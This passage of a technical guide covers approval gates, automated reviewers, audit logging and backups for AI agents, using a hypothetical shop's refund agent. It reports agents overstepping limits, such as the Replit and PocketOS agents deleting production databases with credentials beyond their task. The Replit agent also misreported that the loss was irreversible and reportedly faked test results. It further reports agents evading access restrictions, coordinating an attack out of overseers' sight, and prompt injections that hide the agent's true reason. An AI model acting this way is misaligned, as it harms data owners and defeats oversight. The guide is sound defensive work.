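The repeated policy check catches changes that the tag can't, such as another employee refunding the coffee machine by hand while the request is waiting.

The code that builds the approval page should never use the model's summary of the action, which could describe a £180 refund as £18. Staff may need to read the complaint to judge the claim, so the page should clearly label the complaint as the customer's text. The agent must also be unable to press the approve button. A browser agent working in an employee's logged-in session could press it unless approval requires a separate login.

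People may not know what they are approving even when they can see the full parameters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The gate should show the script, and should also include its contents in the tag because the agent could otherwise change the file after someone approves the command.

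*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens. One contains the same facts as a chronological log, but links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. For the shop, such a screen might show that the same customer has claimed for three broken coffee machines this month.

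Refusals need as much thought as approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a permission. If staff refuse the £180 refund, the agent might propose a £49 refund, which needs no approval, on the same order. The harness should therefore block all further refunds on that order until a member of staff reopens it. If nobody answers before the request expires, the harness should refuse the refund and leave the ticket with staff.

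An approval gate also checks only the actions sent to it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack that split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time without a limit on the total and never with one.

### Approval fatigue

Users of coding agents accept nearly every approval prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the acceptance rate for its coding agent at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. These figures alone don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

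In an experiment described in the second of these articles, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic sells the automated reviewer it compared them with. People guarding their employer's money would probably do better. But these limitations don't easily explain the decline within a session. With call-by-call approval at the shop, one employee handling 1,600 requests in an eight-hour day would reach that stage quickly, passing the fiftieth request after 15 minutes.

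Many users avoid the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study with 16 participants, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

People seem to pay attention to important requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want different software rather than because the plan is dangerous, but they have evidently read it. Approving a plan doesn't replace checks on the tool calls that follow, since an injected instruction may arrive after the approval.

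Applications can also reduce prompts by offering narrower standing permissions, such as permission to email only one company's addresses. Participants in *Options, Not Clicks* chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the interface offered them this way. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, which used simulated approvers, agents completed all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The paper's separate model of fatigue suggests that fewer prompts help only if they concern the actions that matter.

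The shop can test how well its staff review refunds by occasionally adding a plainly wrong one to the queue, with payment disabled. If they approve it, the shop should first check how many requests they review and what the approval page shows them.

### Sandboxes instead of approvals

A sandbox lets an agent work without asking for approval because it limits what any command can reach. It doesn't judge individual actions, so it has no miss rate comparable to a reviewer's. It fails when the team leaves open access that it should have blocked, as the AI Security Institute did with the internet connection in its July test.

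*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes the same objection, that automatic approval inside a sandbox is only as safe as the sandbox's configuration. Anthropic adds that each new capability needs configuring, and that tasks requiring network or host access break the isolation. A sandbox suits a coding agent that edits and tests files, but it can't replace approval of a refund, because the purpose of a refund is to send money outside the sandbox.

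### A second model as reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with review by a second model. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026. As its engineers first described it, read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. The second model checks all other actions in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, erring towards blocking, and the model then reasons at more length about any action the filter flags.

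The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This makes it harder to manipulate the reviewer into approving an action, whether through the agent's arguments or through text planted in a web page. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a small set of cases in which the agent had exceeded a real user's request. Miss rates vary greatly between tests:

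| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 86.4% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | The same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
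| Auto mode, earlier version | 128 ambiguous permission scenarios | 81% |

The last figure comes from an independent test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the risky changes in that test were file edits, which never reached the reviewer. The scenarios were also ambiguous by design, and Anthropic's engineers found that the reviewer performed worst on ambiguous cases. In most of the misses they examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

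The automated reviewer blocked 800 planted commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a tired person adds almost nothing to a competent automated reviewer.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work.

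Automated review can help against prompt injection too. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, the Auto-review mode of OpenAI's Codex reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since changed that mode. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but this is little evidence of the reviewer's effect, because only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it.

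Another objection is that users can't see how the automated reviewer decides. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a survey by Michael and Roesner that found current systems often make people choose between repeated approval and opaque automated review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

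Auto mode's design would also suit the refund agent poorly. It treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user has authorised, which works when a developer is directing a coding agent. The shop's requests come from customers, some of whom are lying. A reviewer like auto mode's would never see the complaint, because it arrives as the result of `read_ticket`, and a reviewer that did read it could be misled.

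The six agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The shop could follow this by having a second model check refunds below £50 and send suspicious ones to staff. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the 90 small refunds would add about one unnecessary request every three days. The ten larger refunds should still go to a person, regardless of the second model's output.

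## Logging what the agent did

Code approves 90 of the shop's 100 daily refunds without human review, so the shop may not learn that one was wrong until the accounts don't balance. Someone then has to work out what happened from whatever the harness recorded.

### What an investigator needs to know

Suppose the shop is looking into a £40 refund for a kettle. The web server's log contains this line:

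```text
2026-12-04T10:42:07Z  POST /refunds  200  account=refund-agent  order=7904  amount=40.00
```

The log line records that a valid account made a valid request and the server accepted it. The line would look the same whether the kettle had arrived broken, the customer had lied, the model had mistaken a question about delivery for a complaint, or the ticket had contained an injected instruction.

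To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know who made the request, what input the model received, what action it proposed, which rule allowed the action, who approved it, what ran, and what changed.

*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) proposes a similar list and adds that a least-privilege policy doesn't prove the agent had least privilege when an incident occurred. The log therefore has to include the permissions the agent had at the time.

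The investigation may also start long after the incident. In one case Goli describes, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files on 18 June 2026. Services Australia, the agency concerned, learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

### A record of one £40 refund

A complete record of the kettle refund might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

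```json
{
  "record_id": "r-88214",
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:42:07Z",
  "trace_id": "t-5613",
  "parent_id": "r-88213",
  "requester": "customer:C-1187",
  "agent": "agent:refund-07",
  "authority": {
    "token_id": "d-3091",
    "scope": "refund:own-orders",
    "expires": "2026-12-04T10:45:00Z"
  },
  "model": "example-model-2026-11-18",
  "prompt_version": "refund-prompt-31",
  "inputs": [
    { "source": "ticket:5613", "trust": "untrusted",
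      "text_ref": "x-70155", "keyed_hash": "9c1e...77b0" },
    { "source": "customer_record:C-1187", "trust": "untrusted",
      "text_ref": "x-70156", "keyed_hash": "41d7...c2f8" }
  ],
  "screening": { "filter_version": "f-9", "score": 0.03, "result": "pass" },
  "proposed": { "tool": "issue_refund", "order_id": "7904",
                "amount": 40.00, "reason": "damaged" },
  "policy": {
    "version": "refund-rule-12",
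    "decision": "allow",
    "facts": { "buyer": "C-1187", "price": 40.00,
               "earlier_refunds": 0, "day_total": 1215.00 }
  },
  "approval": { "required": false, "approver": null },
  "executed": { "order_id": "7904", "amount": 40.00,
                "currency": "GBP", "payment_id": "p-60417" },
  "outcome": { "status": "paid", "order_status": "refunded",
               "day_total": 1255.00 },
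  "previous_hash": "5d0c...e91a",
  "hash": "b7f2...04c6"
}
```

| Field | Question it answers | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| `record_id`, `time` | When did this happen? | A unique number and the harness's own clock |
| `trace_id`, `parent_id` | Which task was it part of? | The ticket's trace and the step that led to this one |
| `requester` | Who asked? | The logged-in customer |
| `agent`, `authority` | Who acted, and within what limits? | The agent's identity and the authority the customer delegated to it |
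| `model`, `prompt_version` | What did the model see? | The exact model, and the version of the shop's instructions and tool descriptions |
| `inputs` | What did the model see? | The source of each text, its trust label and where to find a copy |
| `screening` | What did the model see? | The injection filter's verdict on the ticket |
| `proposed` | What did it propose? | The tool call as the model wrote it |
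| `policy` | Which rule allowed it? | The version of the rule, its decision and the facts it used |
| `approval` | Who approved it? | Nobody, because the refund was below £50; otherwise a named person |
| `executed` | What ran? | The parameters the payment service received |
| `outcome` | What changed? | The payment, the order and the day's total |
| `previous_hash`, `hash` | Has anyone altered the record? | Values computed from this record and the one before it |

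The investigator can now open text `x-70155`. If the customer only asked when the kettle would arrive, the model misread the ticket. If the text tells the agent to issue a refund, it was probably an injection. If the text reports a broken kettle, the agent acted correctly, and the log can't show whether the customer was telling the truth.

The log entry includes both `proposed` and `executed` because a difference between them would show that something changed the call after the model wrote it. It includes the `facts` because prices and totals change, and an investigator can use the recorded values to rerun version 12 of the rule and check that it still gives "allow".

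The harness should also record refused calls, which have no `executed` part. Just before it pays, it should log the upcoming payment in a short entry. If it then crashes, staff will know to check with the payment service.

### What ISM-2159 and AISVS ask for

ISM-2159, from the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends centrally logging all of an agent's tool invocations, external requests and outputs "with sufficient detail to support cyber security incident investigations". The shop therefore needs to log all 1,600 daily tool calls, including each time the agent opens a customer's details or sends an email, as well as refunds. The control doesn't define "sufficient detail", but the shop can use the seven questions to test for it. Its checklist item might read, "Verify that someone outside the team can answer all seven questions about a randomly chosen refund from the log alone."

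AISVS is more specific about what to log. Five days before its release, a change to its text, RicoKomenda's *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12* (2026), moved 12 logging requirements from six other chapters into chapter 12. In that change's numbering, requirement 12.6.5 covers an agent's identity, scope, authorisation decisions, parameters and outcomes. Others cover the provider's exact model identifier (12.1.8), the material a system retrieves for the model (12.1.9), screening results with the classifier's confidence score (12.1.7), and any use of a kill switch (12.6.6).

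The released standard evidently includes the move, because OWASP now uses the number 9.4.3 for credential rotation, and that number used to belong to the requirement on agents' audit records. As with the approval requirements, the final wording and numbers should come from version 1.0.

### Keeping the log trustworthy

The harness has to write the log, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) base their whole design on this assumption in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Trust labels also have to come from the harness. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of a check that relied on tool results to identify their own origin. A single planted line of text defeated it in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

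The agent must not be able to change the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend isolating agents in environments with no write access to logs. For a coding agent, this means the shell can't run under the account that the harness uses for logging. A tester can check this by trying to write to the log, and then delete it, from inside the agent's sandbox.

Append-only storage accepts new records but refuses to change or delete old ones until a set date. Hash chaining reveals tampering if somebody gets around that restriction. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

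hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, rᵢ is the content of record i, and hᵢ is its hash. If someone changes a £400 refund to £40 in record 500, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in record 501.

An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can edit a record and quickly recompute every later hash. Deleting the newest records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The shop should therefore copy the latest hash every few minutes to a system that its log administrators can't change. Shah and Kathrotia describe a research system, the Agent Flight Recorder, that can publish such hashes on a public ledger. It detected edited, deleted and reordered records in tests on synthetic data.

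Chaining is easy to add. In a Microsoft tutorial, one line of code records a tool call and another checks the chain. The tutorial's first example keeps the log in the program's memory, so a team would have to connect it to permanent storage to keep the log after the program stops.

A valid hash chain doesn't prove that the log is complete. Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, proposes a signed, hash-chained archive of an agent's session and says anyone can verify that "every action in the session is accounted for". But the chain covers only actions that the software recorded. If a second tool used the shop's payment key without going through the harness, its payments would be missing from the log, but the chain would still be valid. The shop can find these payments by comparing its refund records with the payment company's statement every day.

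The six agencies recommend that a person review requests to delete logs. The reviewer should be someone whose own work the logs don't cover. Otherwise, the insider who asked the patching agent to "clean up" the firewall logs could approve his own request. If a supplier hosts the agent, the organisation using it should keep its own copy of the records. ISM-2125 similarly recommends that when service providers have access to an organisation's systems, the logs be ones the provider can't modify or delete.

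### Volume, personal data and secrets

The records need little storage. At about 1.5 kilobytes each, the shop's 1,600 daily records would take up less than a gigabyte a year. The prompts are much larger. If the harness queries the model five times for each ticket and each prompt averages 80 kilobytes, storing full copies would add 160 megabytes a day, or 58 gigabytes a year.

Most of that is repetition, since every prompt contains the shop's instructions and everything the agent has read so far. The harness can store each text once and refer to it, as `text_ref` does in the example. Browser agents need far more space because they work from screenshots, which the harness can't fetch again once the page has changed. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand steps produce about half a megabyte of text records, but hundreds of megabytes or more with full screenshots.

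Privacy is a harder problem than storage. Customers put addresses, medical details and sometimes card numbers into their complaints, and a full log of the model's input would collect all of it in one place. A pre-release draft of the AISVS logging chapter, available in Japanese translation as *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, therefore requires teams to log details such as the time, user and model version but, by default, not the text of prompts or responses. It also requires software to mask sensitive data before logging it.

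This conflicts with ISM-2159, which recommends logging the agent's outputs, and would leave an investigator unable to tell a misread ticket from an injected one. The shop can satisfy both by keeping two stores. The main log holds records like the one above, and many staff may search it. The texts go into a separate encrypted store, which only a few people can open and only for a stated reason.

Separate stores also let the shop delete a customer's text without breaking the hash chain, because the chain contains only a hash of the text. That hash should be keyed, meaning it is computed with a secret key, as the tag on an approval is. With an ordinary hash, someone who stole the log could recover short texts, such as phone numbers, by hashing every possibility and looking for a match.

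Masking can also destroy evidence. If the software replaces every bank account number with the same row of asterisks, an investigator can't see that one account appears in 30 different tickets. Replacing each number with its own consistent code hides the number but still lets the investigator see which tickets share an account.

The shop also has to decide how long to keep the texts. A 30-day limit would be good for privacy, but in the Australian case it would have erased the evidence almost two months before the agency heard about the incident, and even a 90-day limit would have been barely long enough.

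### Following work across sub-agents

The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its guidance that operators can't always see when an agent passes part of its task to another agent. If each agent keeps its own log, it may be impossible to tell which one caused a wrong payment.

Tracing solves much of this problem. Suppose the shop adds a coordinator that passes refunds to a payment agent. Every record for a ticket carries the same `trace_id`, and each names the record that led to it:

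```text
r-91002  coordinator    reads ticket 5700                      parent: none
r-91003  coordinator    asks payment agent to refund 8010      parent: r-91002
r-91004  payment agent  proposes a £30 refund on order 8010    parent: r-91003
```

An investigator can follow the parent identifiers from the refund back to the ticket. The harness has to copy these identifiers from one agent to the next, because a model might omit or change them. Each record must also include the authority the agent held at that step, so the investigator can see whether that authority grew between the ticket and the refund.

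A trace usually ends where another company's agent takes over. OWASP's *2. Input threats* describes signed receipts, which bind together hashes of the input, the output and the processing details. If a shop's agent sent a request to a courier's agent and got such a receipt back, the shop could later prove what it had sent and received.

No internet standard for logging agents' actions exists yet. According to a 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, which develops the internet's technical standards, auditing agents requires "linking intent, delegation, authorization, and execution". On 6 July, the IETF declined a request for a session on the subject, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026).

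Parent links also miss agents that influence each other without delegating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an investigation that Goli cites, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. No agent had assigned the work to another, so a tree of delegations would have looked normal. The `inputs` field could reveal the common source, but only if the agents reached the board through a tool the harness recorded.

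### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

The reasoning that many models write before they act is also generated text, and it may not describe what caused the decision. For the kettle, an investigator might read, "The customer reports damage, so a refund is due," even if something else led to the refund. An attacker can also influence the reasoning. The email in the EchoLeak attack instructed Copilot never to mention the email, and an injected ticket could instruct the refund agent to give an innocent reason.

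The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping because it can help reviewers find actions to investigate. The six agencies recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. For example, if the reasoning mentions damage and the ticket doesn't, someone should review the refund.

An investigator can get better evidence by disabling payments and running the recorded inputs through the same model 20 times with a suspicious sentence and 20 times without it. If the model proposes the refund 18 times with the sentence and twice without it, the sentence very probably caused the refund. This test requires the saved texts and the old prompt version, and the provider must still offer the model.

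### Auditing long runs

The refund agent finishes a ticket in a few steps, but a coding agent may work for hours. During a long run, the harness moves text between the context window, the conversation history and memory. A log of tool calls doesn't record those moves. For example, a developer might tell the agent not to touch the production database. If the harness later condenses the conversation and the summary omits that instruction, the agent may change the database. The tool log would show the change but not the omission. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, methods for condensing conversations kept an average of 17% of users' constraints.

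They propose a record at each of eight such moves, including reading a tool's result, condensing the conversation, writing to memory and delegating to another agent. To test the idea, they built a harness and ran it 240 times, half of them with a planted fault, such as a dropped constraint or an approval that the agent used twice. They then compared how well each kind of log revealed the faults:

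| What the log contained | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard OpenTelemetry records | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Records of all eight moves, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| The same records, with a model checking some of them | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

These figures overstate how well the design would work on faults in real systems, because the researchers planted the kinds of fault that their records were meant to reveal. On an earlier benchmark of real failure logs from teams of agents, the best of the three methods first tested identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases.

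When the researchers removed the links showing where each text came from, the share of faulty steps they could identify fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. If a team can add only one thing to its tool log, it should add these sources. Logging them should cause little delay, since writing a record typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for collecting records of what software does. Its conventions for generative AI define shared names for model calls, tool calls and agent steps, so that one monitoring product can read records from several suppliers' agents.

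OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are still changing. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers calls to models, both have the status "Development". (A span is the record of one step in a trace.) Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including details of tool calls in 1.38 and support for the Model Context Protocol in 1.39. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release there by 21 August.

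A team can use these names now if it records which version it followed. Shah and Kathrotia found no fields for trust labels or for how often the agent has used an approval, so the team will have to add its own. It also shouldn't treat its monitoring data as an audit log, because teams often keep only a sample of traces to save money, and the sample may not include the refund somebody asks about.

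### Alerts worth setting

A log helps only after the event unless something checks it as it grows. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules or behavioural baselines that trigger alerts or pause the agent. Seven alerts would suit the shop:

| Alert | What it may reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A payment with no log record, or a record with no payment | A route around the harness, or a crash | A wrong refund that the harness recorded properly |
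| A broken hash chain, or no new records during busy hours | Tampering or failed logging | Actions that the harness never records |
| Five refused calls on one ticket | An injection, or an agent trying ways around a rule | An attack that the rules allow the first time |
| A connection to an unlisted address | Data theft | Data leaving through a permitted service |
| Any access to a decoy customer record | An agent reading beyond its task | Theft of a single real record |
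| Three times the usual number of refunds in an hour | Organised fraud, or an agent stuck in a loop | Fraud spread over several weeks |
| A new model, prompt, rule or permission with no approved change | Tampering or a careless update | A bad change that somebody approved |

Most of these checks compare facts without judging the model's intent, which keeps false alarms down. In the study of replayed logs that Shah and Kathrotia cite, general-purpose rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs lacked approvals and times. At 400 tickets a day, that rate would give the shop about 117 false alarms daily.

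A second model can read the logs for subtler signs, but it will miss a lot. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that, across ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's automated monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time.

Alerts also tend to miss what an agent fails to do. On one coding benchmark, unmet obligations outnumbered forbidden actions, and standard models acting as monitors found at most 49% of violations. If the refund agent closed a ticket about a broken kettle without paying or refusing the refund, an alert would have no suspicious call to flag. The shop can catch this with a daily list of tickets that the agent closed without a refund, a refusal or a handover to staff.

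## Backups, undo and recovery

After an alert, staff have to fix whatever the agent did, which for lost data usually means restoring a backup. Most backup plans are designed for a failed disk, a careless employee or an intruder who has to break in first. An agent already has valid credentials, so it can delete a database without breaking in. If the same credentials also work on the backups, it can delete those too.

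An agent can also do damage slowly. Suppose the shop had a second agent that merged duplicate customer records, 200 a day, and got 1% of them wrong. If nobody noticed for 30 days, there would be 60 wrong merges among 5,940 correct ones. Restoring a copy from before the first mistake would erase a month of orders, and the shop might have few such copies left. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, describes schedules in its *Backups* documentation that keep daily copies for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. After 30 days, every surviving daily and weekly copy would contain wrong merges. For this kind of damage, the harness should save each record's old contents before the agent changes it, so that staff can reverse the 60 wrong merges without undoing the correct ones.

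### Replit and the SaaStr database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain English instructions. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his production database, the live one that users depend on. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent such changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) adds that Lemkin had told the agent not to change code without permission.

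Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an "agent in development deleted data from the production database" (SFist, 2025). The agent apparently didn't have to look for a credential, because the access it had for building the application also reached the live data. The freeze evidently did not block that access.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried Replit's rollback anyway and got his data back. Replit had already documented that a rollback also reverses database changes, as The Stack points out. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry records that the agent had also reportedly produced fake data and false test results. Staff should therefore use documentation and rehearsals, and never the agent that caused the damage, to find out what they can restore.

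Separate development and production databases would have prevented the loss, and Masad announced that Replit would introduce them. ISM-2143, the Australian control against sharing credentials between environments, would also have prevented it if the development agent had held only development credentials.

### PocketOS and its backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

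The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway didn't limit tokens by purpose, so this one could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single call, which took nine seconds and needed no confirmation. The volume held the production data, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it. The newest backup PocketOS could still recover was three months old.

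On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Newer customers were still paying through Stripe but had no account in the restored database.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered it, and Abdelwahab, writing for the company, says the customer has all its data back. *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, attributes the recovery to off-site disaster backups. PocketOS couldn't have counted on getting its data back. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's deletion 11 days earlier, a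 Railway employee had described deletion by the same route as immediate and permanent.

Delayed deletion would have turned the incident into a short outage. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when they were deleted through its dashboard, but the agent used its API, which deleted them immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API as well. A token limited to domain operations would have prevented the deletion, but Railway didn't offer one. PocketOS could have limited its loss to at most a day's data by sending a daily copy to another company, using a credential that wasn't stored on any developer's machine.

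Crane gives a lot of weight to the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted, but Crane says the project's instructions did contain explicit safety rules. His conclusion that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" holds even if the confession is wrong about the agent's reasons.

### Backups out of the agent's reach

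Two of the Australian Signals Directorate's September controls address the weakness that PocketOS discovered. ISM-2151 recommends technically preventing anyone from changing or deleting backups until their retention period ends. The storage service refuses requests to do so, even when the credentials are valid. ISM-2152 recommends segregating backup servers, storage and management consoles from production, with a separate way of logging in to administer them.

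The shop needs backups that are both immutable and separate from production credentials. If a production credential could administer the backup system, an agent might switch off the schedule that makes new backups, even if it couldn't change the existing ones. If backups were separate but not immutable, anyone who stole one administrator's password could erase them. A tester can check both controls on a copy of the system by collecting every credential the agent's machine can reach, then trying each one to confirm that it can't delete a backup, shorten its retention period or stop the next backup from running.

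Because the copies are immutable, the shop can't remove a customer's details from one until its retention period ends, even if the customer asks. A retention period of a week would be better for privacy, but it wouldn't have helped with the 60 wrong merges. The shop might keep daily copies for a month and monthly copies for three months, and record which personal data the copies contain.

### Delays, dry runs and snapshots

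Delayed deletion hides data and erases it later, so the delay has to be longer than staff take to notice the loss. Forty-eight hours is plenty for a database that customers use every minute. But if an agent deleted a rarely used archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday, it would be permanently erased at 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before staff returned on Monday morning. A week would be safer. The agent also must not have permission to erase the hidden data early, and the delay has to cover every route to deletion, including old interfaces that only scripts use. Delayed deletion doesn't help when an agent overwrites a record instead of deleting it.

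A dry run shows what an action would change before it takes effect. Suppose a coding agent has to remove 12 test accounts but writes a condition that matches all 41,000 customers. The harness can run the deletion inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can cancel as a whole, and count the affected rows. If the count is above 50, the harness cancels the transaction and refers the decision to a person. The count has to come from the database, because the model that wrote the wrong condition would probably still give the count as 12. Before an agent deletes a volume, a dry run could list the volume's contents. At PocketOS, that list would have included the production database and its backups.

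A snapshot is a copy that the harness makes just before a risky step, such as a change to the database's structure. If the step goes wrong at 3 p.m., staff can restore the data from 2.59 p.m. instead of from the midnight backup. The harness should not run the step if the snapshot fails, and should store the snapshot where the agent can't delete it.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

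These checks all apply to data that the shop holds, but the refund agent's most harmful actions affect other people's bank accounts and inboxes. The shop should therefore sort the agent's actions by how fully it can undo them. An action is reversible if the shop can restore exactly the earlier state. It is compensable if the shop can only offset the effect with another action, which leaves the original event in place. It is irreversible if there is no adequate remedy.

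| Tool | Class | What staff can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Reversible | Nothing, since the tool changes no data |
| `get_customer_record` | Reversible while the data stays inside the shop | End the session, so that the record leaves the context window |
| `issue_refund` | Compensable, if the recipient cooperates or the payment company can reverse it | Recover the money and correct the order's record |
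| `send_email` | Irreversible | Send a correction, which doesn't make the recipient forget a stranger's address |

If the agent refunds £450 instead of £45, the compensating action is to recover £405. The shop's accounts should then show both the refund and the recovery, because if the first entry were deleted, they would no longer match the bank's records. Ordinary code should also check that nobody has already recovered the money, or the shop might charge the customer twice. The agent shouldn't carry out the recovery itself, because it would need a tool for taking money from customers, which would be more dangerous than the tool for paying them.

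Compensation often works only in part. If half the recipients of wrong refunds returned the money, the shop could still lose £1,500 a day under its £3,000 daily limit on automatic refunds, plus the cost of staff time. When choosing the limit, the shop should assume it will recover nothing, because a fraudster will have moved the money.

A delay can make a hard-to-undo action easy to cancel. For example, the harness can hold each email for ten minutes so that staff have time to cancel it. If it sends the day's refunds together at 6 p.m., staff can stop a wrong refund from the morning before any money is sent. Most customers wouldn't notice a few hours' wait for a refund. The delay helps only if a person or an alert checks the queue before the actions go through. At 400 emails a day, nobody will read them all, so the shop still needs code to choose the recipients.

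### Restoring the shop's database after a deletion at 17:00

Suppose the shop backs up its database of customers, orders and tickets at midnight, and at 17:00 a coding agent that maintains the website deletes the database. Since midnight, the shop has taken 1,200 orders and issued 80 refunds. The agent issued 72 small refunds, totalling £2,160, by itself, and staff approved eight larger ones, totalling £1,600. The shop also keeps an append-only payment record on a separate system that the coding agent can't reach. Each line gives the time, customer, order number, amount and payment number.

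The midnight backup brings back everything up to midnight, so the shop has lost 17 hours of changes. The payment record fills some of the gap:

| Lost since midnight | What the payment record restores | Where the rest might be |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 new orders | Who paid, when and how much | Items and addresses in confirmation emails |
| 80 refunds | All of them | Not needed |
| The agent's running total for the day | £2,160, once code adds up the automatic refunds | Not needed |
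| New complaints | Nothing | The support inbox and the log's store of texts |
| Changed addresses and preferences | Nothing | Perhaps nowhere, so the shop has to ask customers |

The most expensive mistake would be to restart the refund agent as soon as the backup has loaded. Tickets that customers opened yesterday and the agent settled today would appear open again, and their orders would show no refund. The agent could pay these customers a second time without breaking the refund rule, because the rule relies on data from the restored database. The running total would also be zero instead of £2,160, so the agent could issue another £3,000 before staff had to approve anything. Staff might also approve larger repeat refunds, because the approval page wouldn't show the earlier ones.

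The shop should therefore restore in this order:

1. Load the midnight backup onto a separate server, with the agent still switched off.
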